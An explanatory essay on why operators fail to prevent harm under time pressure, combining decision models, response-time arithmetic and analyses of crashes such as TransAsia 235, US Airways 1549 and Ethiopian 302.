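Halving the threshold, the amount of evidence a driver needs before deciding, cuts the decision time by 70% and more than doubles the errors. Doubling the threshold almost eliminates errors, but the decision takes two and a half times as long. In fog the evidence is weaker, so a driver makes as many errors as one in a hurry even though she takes four times as long. An investigator who knows only that someone chose wrongly can't tell whether the person rushed or had poor evidence.

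In laboratory tasks, a lower threshold for deciding explains much of what happens when experimenters tell people to hurry, but it may not explain everything. Rae, Heathcote and colleagues (2014) found in *The Hare and the Tortoise* that stressing speed also reduced the quality of the evidence people used.

The model is a simplification, with only two answers, one of them right, and evidence of constant quality. As a real van gets closer, the evidence improves while the gap shrinks, and the driver might do best to decide on less evidence as time runs out. The model also leaves out the time she needs to turn her head and press the pedal. It doesn't include where she looks, so it explains little about narrowed attention. If she never looks right, she won't notice the cyclist, whatever her threshold.

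Evidence can also consistently support the wrong conclusion. The helicopter instructor over the Potomac was probably watching the wrong airplane, and watching it longer might only have made him more certain it was the right one.

### When experts can be both fast and right

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues asked 26 experienced fire commanders how they had made difficult decisions. In about four out of five of the 156 decisions they examined, the commanders had recognised the kind of situation they were in and known what to do. The researchers had expected them to weigh up at least two options.

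Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. A commander recognizes a familiar kind of fire, so she knows what to watch for, what should happen next and what usually works. She considers options one at a time rather than comparing them. If she has time, she imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular building. If she foresees a problem, she changes the plan or considers the next one that comes to mind.

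Experts also use recognition to notice when something doesn't fit. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The fire didn't respond to the water, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He ordered his men out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon after. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known existed. His awareness was incomplete, but he noticed that the fire didn't match his expectations and acted on that.

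Experts get more from each glance, so their drift in the model is higher. In the table, a hurried expert makes as few errors as a careful ordinary driver and takes a quarter of the time.

Chess is a better test because researchers can check the moves. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that results in blitz chess, where players have less than 5% of the normal time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. Strong players therefore keep much of their advantage even when they have hardly any time to calculate. But Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, found that even grandmasters made more serious errors in rapid games, about seven per thousand moves compared with about five in slower games.

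Klein's interviews are good evidence of how commanders decide, but weaker evidence that they decide well. The commanders described their own decisions from memory, and nobody could rerun a fire to see whether another choice would have worked better.

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can trust quick recognition when the environment is regular enough for the same signs to mean the same thing and they have had long practice with clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. A person's confidence in a judgment is not a reliable sign that these conditions are met.

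Engine failures in airliners meet the first condition better than the second, because their signs are fairly regular but most pilots see them only in simulators, often when they know what is coming. Landman's pilots had practised stall recovery, yet most didn't begin it correctly when they weren't expecting a stall. Varied practice may help. In another of Landman's experiments, described by Heather Montague for Delft University of Technology, training with varied and unpredictable events prepared pilots better than training with predictable ones. Pilots can also learn techniques for recovering their composure, but *Recovery from startle and surprise* notes that earlier studies had tested these only in simulators.

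### TransAsia flight 235

On 4 February 2015, an ATR 72, a twin-engine propeller plane, crashed into a river less than three minutes after taking off from Songshan Airport in Taipei, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. A captain was flying, a second captain was monitoring, and a first officer was observing from the jump seat.

The Aviation Safety Council's *Aviation Occurrence Report* (2016), the official Taiwanese investigation, found that a fault had probably triggered a system meant for engine failures. The system feathered the propeller of engine 2, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow so it produced no thrust. Engine 1 was working normally.

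| Seconds after the warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | At 1,200 feet, a master warning sounds, and a display shows the procedure for a failure of engine 2 |
| 3 | Autopilot disconnects |
| 5 | Flying captain says he will pull back engine 1. The monitoring captain asks him to wait and cross-check, but he has already reduced its power |
| 22 | Monitoring captain begins the engine failure check |
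| 27 | Flying captain says "pull back number one" and reduces its power again. As he does so, the monitoring captain confirms that engine 2 has failed |
| 31 | Aircraft reaches its highest point, 1,630 feet, and a brief stall warning follows a second later |
| 35–37 | Stall warning sounds again. Engine 1 goes to idle, and the lever for engine 2 goes forward |
| 46 | Crew cut off fuel to engine 1 |
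| 57 | Monitoring captain declares an emergency |
| 89 | Monitoring captain realises that they have lost both engines |
| 91 | Flying captain calls for a restart, at 545 feet |
| 109 | Flying captain says he pulled back the wrong side, and the aircraft begins its final stall |
| 117 | Aircraft rolls steeply to the left, and its wing hits a taxi on an overpass |

The flying captain chose an engine within five seconds, before anyone had done the check that would have identified the failed one. This looks like premature closure. He had a chance to correct himself when the other captain said that engine 2 had failed, but he answered "okay" and left engine 1 at reduced power. He named engine 1 aloud three times, so he didn't simply reach for the wrong lever. The Council describes him as confused about which engine had failed, and found that he hadn't taken proper account of what his colleague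 told him.

A low threshold in the drift-diffusion model doesn't explain this very well. The display named engine 2, so even a brief look should have given him strong evidence. More likely, he didn't look, or he looked and didn't take it in.

The flying captain also had more time than he used. The other captain named the right engine less than ten seconds after starting the check. The Council concluded that the crew could have prevented the accident by first stabilising the aircraft, then identifying the failed engine and following the procedure. The flying captain had instead disconnected the autopilot, which gave him more to do and left him less able to assess the problem.

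Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because the other captain had the same amount of time and identified the right engine. The flying captain's training records showed continued difficulty with emergencies, including engine failures at take-off, and another airline had earlier ended his training because he didn't meet its standards. The crew had also skipped the briefing that would have prepared them for a failure.

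The aircraft may have made recognition harder. The pilot had flown more than 3,000 hours on the older ATR 72-500 but only about 250 on this model, the 72-600. Its electronic displays didn't always show information in the same place as the older instruments, so he might have looked in the wrong place for what he needed.

When the crew realised that they had lost both engines, they had 28 seconds left, too few to restart one and recover.

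### Jeju Air flight 2216

The Jeju Air flight 2216 accident may turn out to be similar. The aircraft struck birds as it came in to land at Muan in South Korea on 29 December 2024, and 179 of the 181 people on board died. The final report isn't out, but investigators are due to publish it by June 2027, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported on 30 November 2026.

The preliminary findings on the Jeju Air crash again involve the shutdown of the wrong engine. According to Arab News' *Jeju Air crash families denounce report blaming pilot error*, investigators said the pilot proposed shutting down engine 2, on the right, but that the flight data recorder showed the left engine shutting down. The pilots' union rejected the findings, and a representative of the victims' families said the investigators hadn't properly explained the evidence from the recorders.

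According to the Greek news site Newsbomb, a New York Times investigation found that the pilots seem to have made the crisis worse by acting too quickly, perhaps because they were startled. They decided to abandon the landing nine seconds after noticing the birds.

If the preliminary findings are right, the error on the Jeju flight may have differed from the one on TransAsia 235. The TransAsia captain named the wrong engine and then shut it down. On the Jeju flight, the pilot named one engine and the other shut down, which could mean that the crew meant to shut down the named engine but operated the wrong control.

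## When correct awareness comes too late to act on

The crew of TransAsia 235 did not understand their situation until it was too late to restart an engine, and the crew of the jet over the Potomac pulled up only a second before the collision. Both crews needed to understand their situation sooner, because by the time they did, knowing more would not have helped.

### The time budget

An operator can prevent harm only if everything that has to happen fits into the time available:

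time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond ≤ time available

Awareness covers only noticing and understanding. An operator can do both perfectly and still fail because what follows also takes time, including the system's own response, which is easy to forget. A car needs distance to stop, a jet engine needs time to spin up, and a loaded tanker may need several kilometres to stop.

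The time budget is the available time minus the time the system takes to respond. The response time covers everything the person does up to the first movement of a hand or foot. The condition is then that the response time must not exceed the time budget.

The stages can overlap, which saves time. For example, a driver may lift her foot off the accelerator before she knows what is wrong. In a team, the total time is usually longer, because a controller who notices a conflict must put it into words, and a pilot must then hear the message, understand it, decide and act.

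An opponent can also deliberately shorten the time available to respond. Endsley and Jones define the tempo of a military operation as the time it takes to assess a situation, plan an action and carry it out. A side that does this faster can change the situation before the other side finishes responding. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition produced a new plan for its air missions every 72 hours, a cycle that had typically taken weeks.

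### A driver who understands and still crashes

Suppose the driver from the junction is now on a motorway, doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h), when she comes over a rise and sees a stationary lorry 120 metres ahead. Her car can brake at 7.5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, or 900/15, which is 60 metres. She can therefore travel 60 metres before she has to brake, which at 30 m/s gives her a time budget of 2.0 seconds.

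Now suppose she begins braking after 2.72 seconds, the average time drivers in experiments take to resume control from an automated car. By then she has covered 81.6 metres and has 38.4 left. The square of her speed at impact is 900 − 2 × 7.5 × 38.4, or 324, so she hits the lorry at 18 m/s, about 65 km/h. She may have known exactly what the lorry was, how far away it was and what would happen if she didn't stop.

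For any response time *t* between two and four seconds, her impact speed is √(450(*t* − 2)).

| Braking begins after | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 2.0 seconds | 0 |
| 2.1 seconds | 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) |
| 2.5 seconds | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| 2.72 seconds | 18 m/s (65 km/h) |
| 3.0 seconds | 21 m/s (76 km/h) |
| 4.0 seconds | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |

A driver at 108 km/h who brakes a tenth of a second too late hits the obstacle at 24 km/h, because the car travels an extra three metres before braking, and a braking car loses its last 24 km/h in its last three metres. Braking late is still far better than not braking, because the energy of a crash depends on the square of the speed. A car that has slowed from 108 to 65 km/h hits with 36% of the energy it would have had without braking.

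The time budget also depends on which action she chooses. If the next lane is empty and the car can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², she needs about 0.9 seconds to move two metres over, so she could begin to swerve as late as 3.1 seconds after seeing the lorry. At 2.72 seconds she can no longer stop in time but can still steer around it, so a driver who knows only that she must stop will brake and miss her last chance to avoid the crash. The 3.1-second figure ignores the time the car takes to begin turning and whether she can keep control of it afterwards.

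### Why an average response time misleads

People's response times vary unevenly, because they can't fall below zero but a few people take very long. Researchers often describe such times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. If the median is 2 seconds and the log standard deviation is 0.4, half of drivers respond within 2 seconds, and about two-thirds take between 1.3 and 3.0 seconds.

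By this calculation, 15.5% of drivers would miss a budget of 3 seconds. The natural logarithm of 3/2, divided by 0.4, is 1.01, and 15.5% of cases in a bell curve lie more than 1.01 standard deviations above the middle. The table gives the percentage for other budgets, and the distance at which the driver would have to see the lorry to have that much time.

| Distance at first sight | Time budget | Drivers who respond too late |
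|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 2 seconds | 50% |
| 150 m | 3 seconds | 15.5% |
| 180 m | 4 seconds | 4% |
| 210 m | 5 seconds | 1% |
| 266 m | 6.9 seconds | 0.1% |

The mean response time in this example is 2.17 seconds, yet nearly one driver in six would crash with a budget of 3 seconds. A road designer who compared only the mean with that budget would see a comfortable margin. To reduce crashes to one driver in a thousand, drivers would need more than three times the mean response time.

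Training should therefore put more effort into speeding up the slowest responses than the typical ones. If training made everyone 10% faster, the share of drivers who missed the 3-second budget would fall from 15.5% to 10%. If it instead halved the log standard deviation without changing the median, the share would fall to 2%.

The slowest responses are also the hardest to measure. Researchers can learn almost nothing about the slowest 1% from an experiment with 40 drivers, and people who know they are being studied may be more ready to respond than they would be on an ordinary drive home.

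### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 struck a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later, the crew landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived.

For the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), investigators used a simulator to test whether the crew could have reached a runway, with pilots starting just before the bird strike. After discarding five runs with poor data or simulator faults, they had 15 in which the pilot turned towards an airport immediately. They also reported one run in which the pilot turned after 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do.

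| Runway | Turn | Runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia 13 | Immediate | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia 22 | Immediate | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro 19 | Immediate | 2 | 1 |
| LaGuardia 13 | After 35 seconds | 1 | 0 |

With an immediate turn, then, the pilots landed in 8 of 15 runs, or 53%. With the delay, they failed in the only attempt.

One run is too few to estimate a failure rate. But even though the simulator pilots had been fully briefed and knew the engines were about to fail, they missed the runway in almost half of the immediate turns. The flight data also show that the real aircraft descended from 3,060 to 1,650 feet between 19 and 59 seconds after the bird strike, using some of that height to gain speed. A crew that spent those seconds working out what had happened would have had much less height left for the glide back.

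*A final look at Flight 1549* (MPR News, 2010) reports that Airbus told investigators a return to LaGuardia was technically feasible, but that the river landing seemed the most appropriate decision. These can both be true, because the aircraft could have glided to the runway if someone had turned it at once, but nobody could have had a good reason to do so that soon. There was almost no time to begin a return, and any realistic response would have taken longer.

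The real crew acted quickly. The captain took control about 12 seconds after the strike and called for the checklist five seconds later. A minute after the strike, he told the controller that they might end up in the Hudson. Like the driver who steers because it is too late to brake, he chose an action he still had time to complete. He later said that turning towards LaGuardia would have been an irrevocable choice, because it would have ruled out every other option.

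Landing on the river was also risky. In 11 of 12 simulator runs of the water landing, pilots came down more steeply than the aircraft's certification for ditching assumed, as the captain had done. But the NTSB concluded that his decision gave the people on board the best chance of survival, and the first ferry reached them within four minutes.

#### The time that went on the engines

The crew understood the most important parts of their situation but had an incomplete picture of the engines' condition. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines, as the checklist required. They were still burning fuel, but the geese had damaged them too badly for the pilots to restore enough thrust, and no cockpit instrument could have shown this.

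Airbus had designed the three-page checklist for a failure above 20,000 feet, where a crew has far more time. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* records that the pilots completed nine of the 15 steps in the checklist's first part and none of the other two parts, so they never reached the steps for ditching. The captain did start the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, without waiting to reach that step. The NTSB judged this critical because it maintained electrical power, which kept the automatic stall protection working.

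The board recommended a checklist for double engine failures at low altitude, and engine controls that could show pilots when thrust cannot be recovered. Such a display might have given the first officer another half minute to prepare for the ditching. LaGuardia would still not have been a good choice, given how often the immediate turns failed.

### Air India flight 171

On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171 crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 260 people. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025), the fuel control switches for both of the Boeing 787's engines moved from "run" to "cutoff" about three seconds after lift-off. Investigators have not determined why they moved. Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) reported at the start of December 2026 that the bureau had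 not published its final report or set a date for it.

The timing of the attempted recovery is public, however. StratPost's *Timeline* quotes it from the bureau's report.

| Seconds after cutoff | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both switches move to "cutoff", about a second apart |
| 10 | Switch for engine 1 returns to "run" |
| 14 | Switch for engine 2 returns to "run" |
| 23 | One of the pilots transmits a Mayday call |
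| 29 | Flight recording stops |

Once a switch is back at "run", the electronic controller relights the engine automatically. Engine 1's core had begun to speed up again. Engine 2 relit, but its core was still slowing down while the controller repeatedly added fuel. The recording ended 19 seconds after engine 1's switch was returned to "run" and 15 seconds after engine 2's. Neither engine recovered enough thrust in that time to keep the aircraft flying.

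Here the system's response, the last term of the sum, took longer than the time left. Investigators have not published when either pilot noticed the loss of fuel, so outsiders can't tell how much of the first ten seconds went to each of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. It is also unclear how much sooner the switches would have had to be moved back for the aircraft to stay in the air.

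### Putting numbers on lateness in nuclear plants

Crews in nuclear control rooms usually have minutes or hours to respond to a problem. Safety analysts use time-reliability curves to try to estimate how likely a crew is to run out of time. These curves give the probability that a crew has still not correctly diagnosed the problem after a certain time. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the best-known curve in 1983, in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*.

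| Time since the first clear signal | Probability of no correct diagnosis | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Certain | |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 to certain |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 60 minutes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 to 3 in 1,000 |
| About a day | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3 million to 3 in 10,000 |

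These values are for a single abnormal event. If a second event follows closely, its curve starts ten minutes later. For a rough first assessment of a plant's risks, Swain and Guttmann offered a more cautious curve, with a failure probability of 1 in 2 at ten minutes and 1 in 10 at twenty.

An analyst first subtracts the time the crew needs to act. Suppose the reactor core will be damaged in 30 minutes unless the crew opens a valve, which takes ten minutes. That leaves 20 minutes for diagnosis, so the probability of failure is 1 in 100. An analyst who forgot to subtract the ten minutes would put it at 1 in 1,000. Another method, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also separates diagnosis from action.

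Swain and Guttmann based the curve on expert judgement because serious accidents at nuclear plants are too rare to supply the data. Their ranges are wide. At 20 minutes, the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. A report for the NRC that cites a 1980 version of their work said that analysts still needed efficient and valid techniques for turning expert judgement into error probabilities. Later methods have the same problem. IDHEAS, for example, which the NRC describes as building on the strengths of earlier methods, represents uncertainty about time explicitly, but its error probabilities still come from a panel of experts.

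The curve's shape is more informative than its exact values. A lognormal distribution with a median of 4.6 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.61 matches the handbook at 10 and 30 minutes and comes close at 20. But at an hour it gives a failure probability of about 1 in 86,000, nearly nine times lower than the handbook's. The handbook's value is more plausible because a crew that still has the wrong diagnosis after an hour may have settled on a false explanation rather than just being slow.

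### Making the budget longer

The simplest way to gain time is to slow down. At 25 m/s instead of 30, the driver's car stops in 42 metres, which leaves her 78 metres, or 3.1 seconds, to respond before she must brake. Slowing by a sixth gives her over 50% more time to respond. With the lognormal response times above, her risk of responding too late falls from 50% to 13%.

An organisation can do the same by requiring more separation. Controllers at Mumbai airport use a "time to threshold", the number of seconds before an arriving aircraft reaches the start of the runway. They must not clear another aircraft for take-off once this is below 65 seconds. The Free Press Journal's *What Led to 2024 Mumbai Airport Runway Incursion?* describes how a controller cleared a jet for take-off at 35 seconds in June 2024. The arriving jet touched down in the same second that the departing jet lifted off about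 465 metres further along the runway.

Nobody was hurt, since both aircraft did what the controller expected. India's investigators pointed out that he had not allowed for an aborted take-off or for the landing crew deciding late to climb away. A limit of this kind has to leave time for those cases too. Their final report also recommends studying pilots' reaction times to help set the intervals, according to Mint's *AAIB asks DGCA to conduct audits of busiest airports*.

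#### Earlier alerts

An alert that comes a second earlier gives the operator an extra second to respond, if they would not have noticed the problem otherwise. But earlier alerts require predicting further ahead, and those predictions are wrong more often. Real emergencies are also rare, so even an accurate system gives mostly false alarms. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a real emergency, and a system detects 99% of those while wrongly reacting to only one harmless encounter in 1,000. In 10,000 encounters, it will give about one true alarm and ten false ones. Operators who have learned this may take longer to respond, which uses up some of the time the earlier alert was meant to add.

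#### Rehearsed actions

Practice shortens the time people need to understand and decide, and so does deciding in advance. Before every take-off, an airline crew calculate a speed called V1. If an engine fails below it, they stop, and if one fails above it, they continue, because the runway may no longer be long enough to stop on. A pilot who hears a bang at 140 knots doesn't have to weigh the length of the runway against the weight of the aircraft, because the crew did that at the gate.

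This approach requires someone to recognise the situation first, which surprise can hinder, as it did for Landman's pilots. A rehearsed action can also use up the available time if it doesn't suit the situation, as the relight attempts on flight 1549 did.

### Taking the person out of the sum

If even a quick person can't respond in time, a machine has to act. Automatic emergency braking uses radar or cameras to detect an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't.

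In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (2017), Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared US crash rates for cars that had these systems with rates for cars of the same models whose buyers had not ordered them. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the back of other vehicles 27% less often, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often. For crashes with injuries, the reductions were 20% and 56%.

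The difference between the figures for warning and braking is roughly the benefit lost to drivers' response time, although the two systems were fitted to different car models. People who pay extra for safety equipment may also drive more carefully, which would make both systems look more effective than they are. Cicchino adjusted for several influences on crash risk but couldn't measure caution directly.

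Automatic braking also fails when its sensors detect a hazard too late. In a 2022 study of systems that also detect pedestrians, Cicchino found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no reduction on unlit roads in the dark or where the speed limit was 50 mph or more.

A car that brakes for no reason can cause the kind of crash it should prevent, because the driver behind suddenly has limited time to react. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unprompted emergency braking. Six of the complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. We can't reliably estimate how often the fault occurs from complaints, because many drivers never file one and nobody had verified these.

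Designers can reduce false activations by making the system wait for stronger evidence, but waiting leaves less time to brake. Suppose a car approaching the stationary lorry brakes automatically 2.3 seconds after the lorry comes into view, after waiting for stronger evidence that the lorry is in its path. The car hits the lorry at 11.6 m/s, much slower than the 18 m/s of the driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds. A system that allowed more false activations could have braked earlier and stopped in time.

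Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up.

A cockpit recording made public in 2016 shows how an automatic ground collision avoidance system can help when a pilot can't act. A student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying another F-16, saw what was happening and shouted at him over the radio to recover. The instructor understood the situation correctly, but he could only call out, and the student couldn't hear him. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

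The system's designers ranked their requirements: it must first do no harm, then not get in the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up could ruin an attack or put the aircraft in the path of another. Pilots would also have switched off a system that kept interrupting them. So it acts at almost the last possible moment, when a pilot who intended to recover would normally have done so already and too little time remains for a person to act.

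## Why people who understand the situation can still fail

A person can understand a situation correctly, have plenty of time and still fail to prevent harm. When Endsley reviewed aircraft accidents involving human error, she found that in 26.6% of cases the crew made a poor decision even though they seemed to know enough to make a good one.

Problems with awareness itself are more common. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, counted them as a major cause of 88% of the human-error accidents at major air carriers from 1989 to 1992. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so if they describe similar accidents, some crews had both problems. For example, a crew can misjudge the weather early in a flight and later understand an engine fire correctly but handle it badly.

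Neither figure measures how often crews who understood a situation prevented harm, because accident reviews leave out flights that end well. Whether a crew "seemed to know enough" is also a judgement made afterwards.

### What else has to go right

Suppose the driver is coming down a long mountain road at 60 km/h when the brake pedal goes soft. She realises at once that the brakes have overheated and will soon stop working, and she knows there is a sharp bend two kilometres ahead. She has the awareness she needs at all three levels, and she has two minutes to act before she reaches the bend.

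A driver who understands the situation may still not know what to do, because nobody has told her that in a low gear the engine would hold the car back. Some emergencies have no known remedy, so the operator has to invent one.

A driver whose brakes have failed may know more than one remedy and still choose the wrong one. She could pull the handbrake hard, lock the rear wheels and spin, when shifting to a low gear would have slowed the car safely.

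She may also choose correctly but lack the skill to get this gearbox into second at speed, because she has driven automatics for twenty years. Or she may have the skill, but her hand goes to fourth by mistake. Practice would teach her to make the shift, but even skilled people make slips like this. The Jeju Air crew may have made one, if the preliminary findings are right.

A passenger may understand everything and still have no authority to act. On TransAsia 235, the monitoring captain knew which engine had failed, but his colleague had his hand on the power levers.

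People who understand the situation can still fail if their equipment can't do what they need it to do. A driver going downhill might shift into second gear to slow down, only to find the slope too steep for the engine to hold the car back. On US Airways Flight 1549, the engines were too badly damaged to restart.

Finally, other people may get in the way. For example, the driver of a runaway vehicle may steer for an escape lane, a bed of deep gravel meant for such vehicles, and find a camper van parked in it.

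If she has a 95% chance of getting past each of these seven risks, and they are independent, her chance of getting past them all is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. She would crash about three times in ten despite understanding the situation perfectly, and making her more aware would not improve her chances. At 90% each, she would crash slightly more often than not. In practice the risks are not independent, since a skilled driver probably also knows more remedies, so her chances would be somewhat better than this.

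### Pilots who could use what they knew

Endsley and Jones report that in Endsley's 1990 study of simulated air combat, awareness was significantly related to performance only among pilots with the technical and operational ability to take advantage of it. For example, knowing that an enemy is closing from behind is of little use to a pilot who can't outturn him. Endsley and Jones also cite a 1989 study in which combat pilots' performance depended on a combination of their awareness and their choice of when to fire.

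This kind of evidence is weaker than it sounds. A relationship can be statistically significant in one group and not in another just because the second group is smaller or its members are more alike. To show that the relationship depends on ability, researchers would have to test whether it differs between the two groups.

Caution can make up for poor awareness, as it did for some pilots in the 1990 study. One way it can do this is by reducing how much a person needs to know. Suppose the driver is in fog that hides everything beyond 40 metres, and takes 1.5 seconds to respond. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), she needs 57 metres to stop, so she could hit a stationary lorry. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), she needs 37.5 metres. She still doesn't know whether there is a lorry ahead, but she can stop in time if she sees one.

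Caution has drawbacks, and Endsley and Jones suggest that how much uncertainty people accept depends on how long they have to look for more information and on the consequences of being wrong. Caution also protects people only against gaps in their knowledge that they are aware of, such as not knowing what the fog is hiding.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed about five minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had recognised that the aircraft was trimming its own nose down and had switched off the motor responsible, but they could not then reverse the trim it had already applied.

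Pilots trim a 737 by tilting the whole stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, until the aircraft flies steadily without anyone pushing or pulling on the control column. They normally do this with switches on the control wheel, which run an electric motor. If they can't use the motor, they can turn a trim wheel by hand.

The MAX also had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could use the same motor to push the nose down. It did so when a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Just after lift-off, the left sensor failed and its reading rose to almost 75 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15.

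Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, EAIB (2022), reconstructed the flight from its recorders.

| Seconds after the sensor failed | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Captain's control column starts to shake, a warning of a stall, although the aircraft isn't stalling |
| 39 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt |
| 72 | Autopilot disconnects by itself |
| 76 | Flaps finish retracting, and MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds |
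| 90 | Captain trims the nose up for 2 seconds |
| 98 | MCAS pushes the nose down again |
| 104 | Captain trims the nose up for 9 seconds, which interrupts MCAS |
| 111 | First officer suggests cutting out the trim motor, and the captain agrees |
| 114 | Crew cut out the motor |
| 119 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabiliser doesn't move |
| 157 | Overspeed warning starts and continues until the end |
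| 185 | First officer tries the hand wheel and reports that it isn't working |
| 264 | A click suggests that the crew have switched the motor back on |
| 277 | MCAS pushes the nose down for 5 seconds |
| 300 | Recording ends |

#### Why they could not trim by hand

Cutting out the motor stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the pilots' own trim switches. According to FlightGlobal's report on the Ethiopians' interim findings, the stabiliser was 2.5 units from where it should have been, on a scale of 0 to 17. To keep the nose up, the crew had to pull the column with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kg) for two and a half minutes.

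Correcting the trim by hand would have taken about 40 turns of the wheel. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, which reproduces much of the final report's analysis, says the load on the stabiliser was so great that turning the wheel probably needed both of one pilot's hands, or both pilots. But the captain needed both hands for the column, and he kept asking the first officer to pull with him. The nose rose when both men pulled and dropped when only one did, so they couldn't spare the first officer to turn the wheel.

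Boeing's training manual describes a technique for this. The pilot eases off the column, which reduces the load on the stabiliser, and the crew turn the wheel while the load is lower. But easing off also lets the nose fall, and the aircraft was only about 3,000 feet above the airfield when the overspeed warning began, half a minute before the first officer tried the wheel.

Correcting the trim with the motor before cutting the motor out would have been far easier. The second MCAS activation lasted about seven seconds and must have moved the stabiliser roughly 1.9 units, judging by how far the first one moved it. The captain reversed that by trimming for nine seconds. At the same rate, about 12 more seconds on the switch would have corrected the remaining 2.5 units.

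He had reasons to stop trimming. After another 737 MAX, flown by Lion Air, crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing issued a bulletin with a note that pilots could use electric trim before cutting out the trim motor. But the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and the crew's training called for cutting it out immediately. Pilots also normally press the trim switch for only two or three seconds at a time. In simulator tests, crews who tried to repeat what the pilots of flight 302 had done found it instinctive to keep trimming until the force on the column went away. But the simulator crews knew what was about to happen, and knowing that made a large difference to Landman's pilots when they had to recover from a stall.

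#### How much the crew understood

Flight 302 is only partly a case of people failing despite understanding the situation. The crew recognised the trim problem and knew the procedure for it, but they probably never noticed that the engines stayed at take-off thrust throughout. The autothrottle should have reduced the thrust after take-off, but false sensor data prevented it, and nothing warned the crew.

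The pilots may not have known which indications of their speed to believe. The shaking control column and the red and black stripes beside the captain's speed display both indicated that they were flying dangerously slowly, while the number on the display kept rising. Then the overspeed warning sounded. Both pilots said "speed", but neither reduced the thrust. They first mentioned the sensor, which they called the "left alpha vane", 50 seconds before the recording ended.

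France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, thought the effort of pulling on the column had probably reduced the pilots' awareness and their capacity to think. If so, being unable to fix the first problem made it harder for them to notice the second.

Investigators have not established why the crew switched the motor back on. The crew may have wanted to raise the nose, since the captain had just said that the pitch wasn't enough, and with the hand wheel stuck, the motor was the only other way to move the stabiliser. The recorder shows two short nose-up trim inputs at about that time, which fits this explanation. But switching the motor on also let MCAS move the stabiliser again, and it did so about five seconds after the second input ended.

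#### What the investigators disagreed about

The Ethiopian report gives one probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, and describes the activation as unrecoverable. It lists only contributing factors that concern the aircraft's design or what Boeing told pilots and airlines. Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and deal with it using the column, the electric trim and the existing checklist, but it had not evaluated all the other alerts the same fault could set off.

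BEA (2023) agreed with the Ethiopian investigators about the part MCAS played, but found their analysis of the crew's performance inadequate, especially for the period before MCAS first activated. The pilots had not followed the procedures for a stall warning and for unreliable airspeed, and the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot although the stall procedure was to disengage it. Later they used too little electric trim and didn't reduce thrust. The BEA also criticised the airline for distributing the MCAS information through an electronic system that couldn't show whether pilots had understood it.

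The NTSB (2022) published its comments separately because Ethiopian investigators had left them out of the final report. It accepted that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed at the time. It wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor management of thrust.

The EAIB looked for reasons behind some of these actions. Boeing's training manual recommended using automatic flight as much as possible in abnormal situations, to reduce workload. The bulletin issued after the Lion Air crash could also suggest that the sensor fault occurred only in manual flight. A captain who read it that way might well have expected the autopilot to end the problem.

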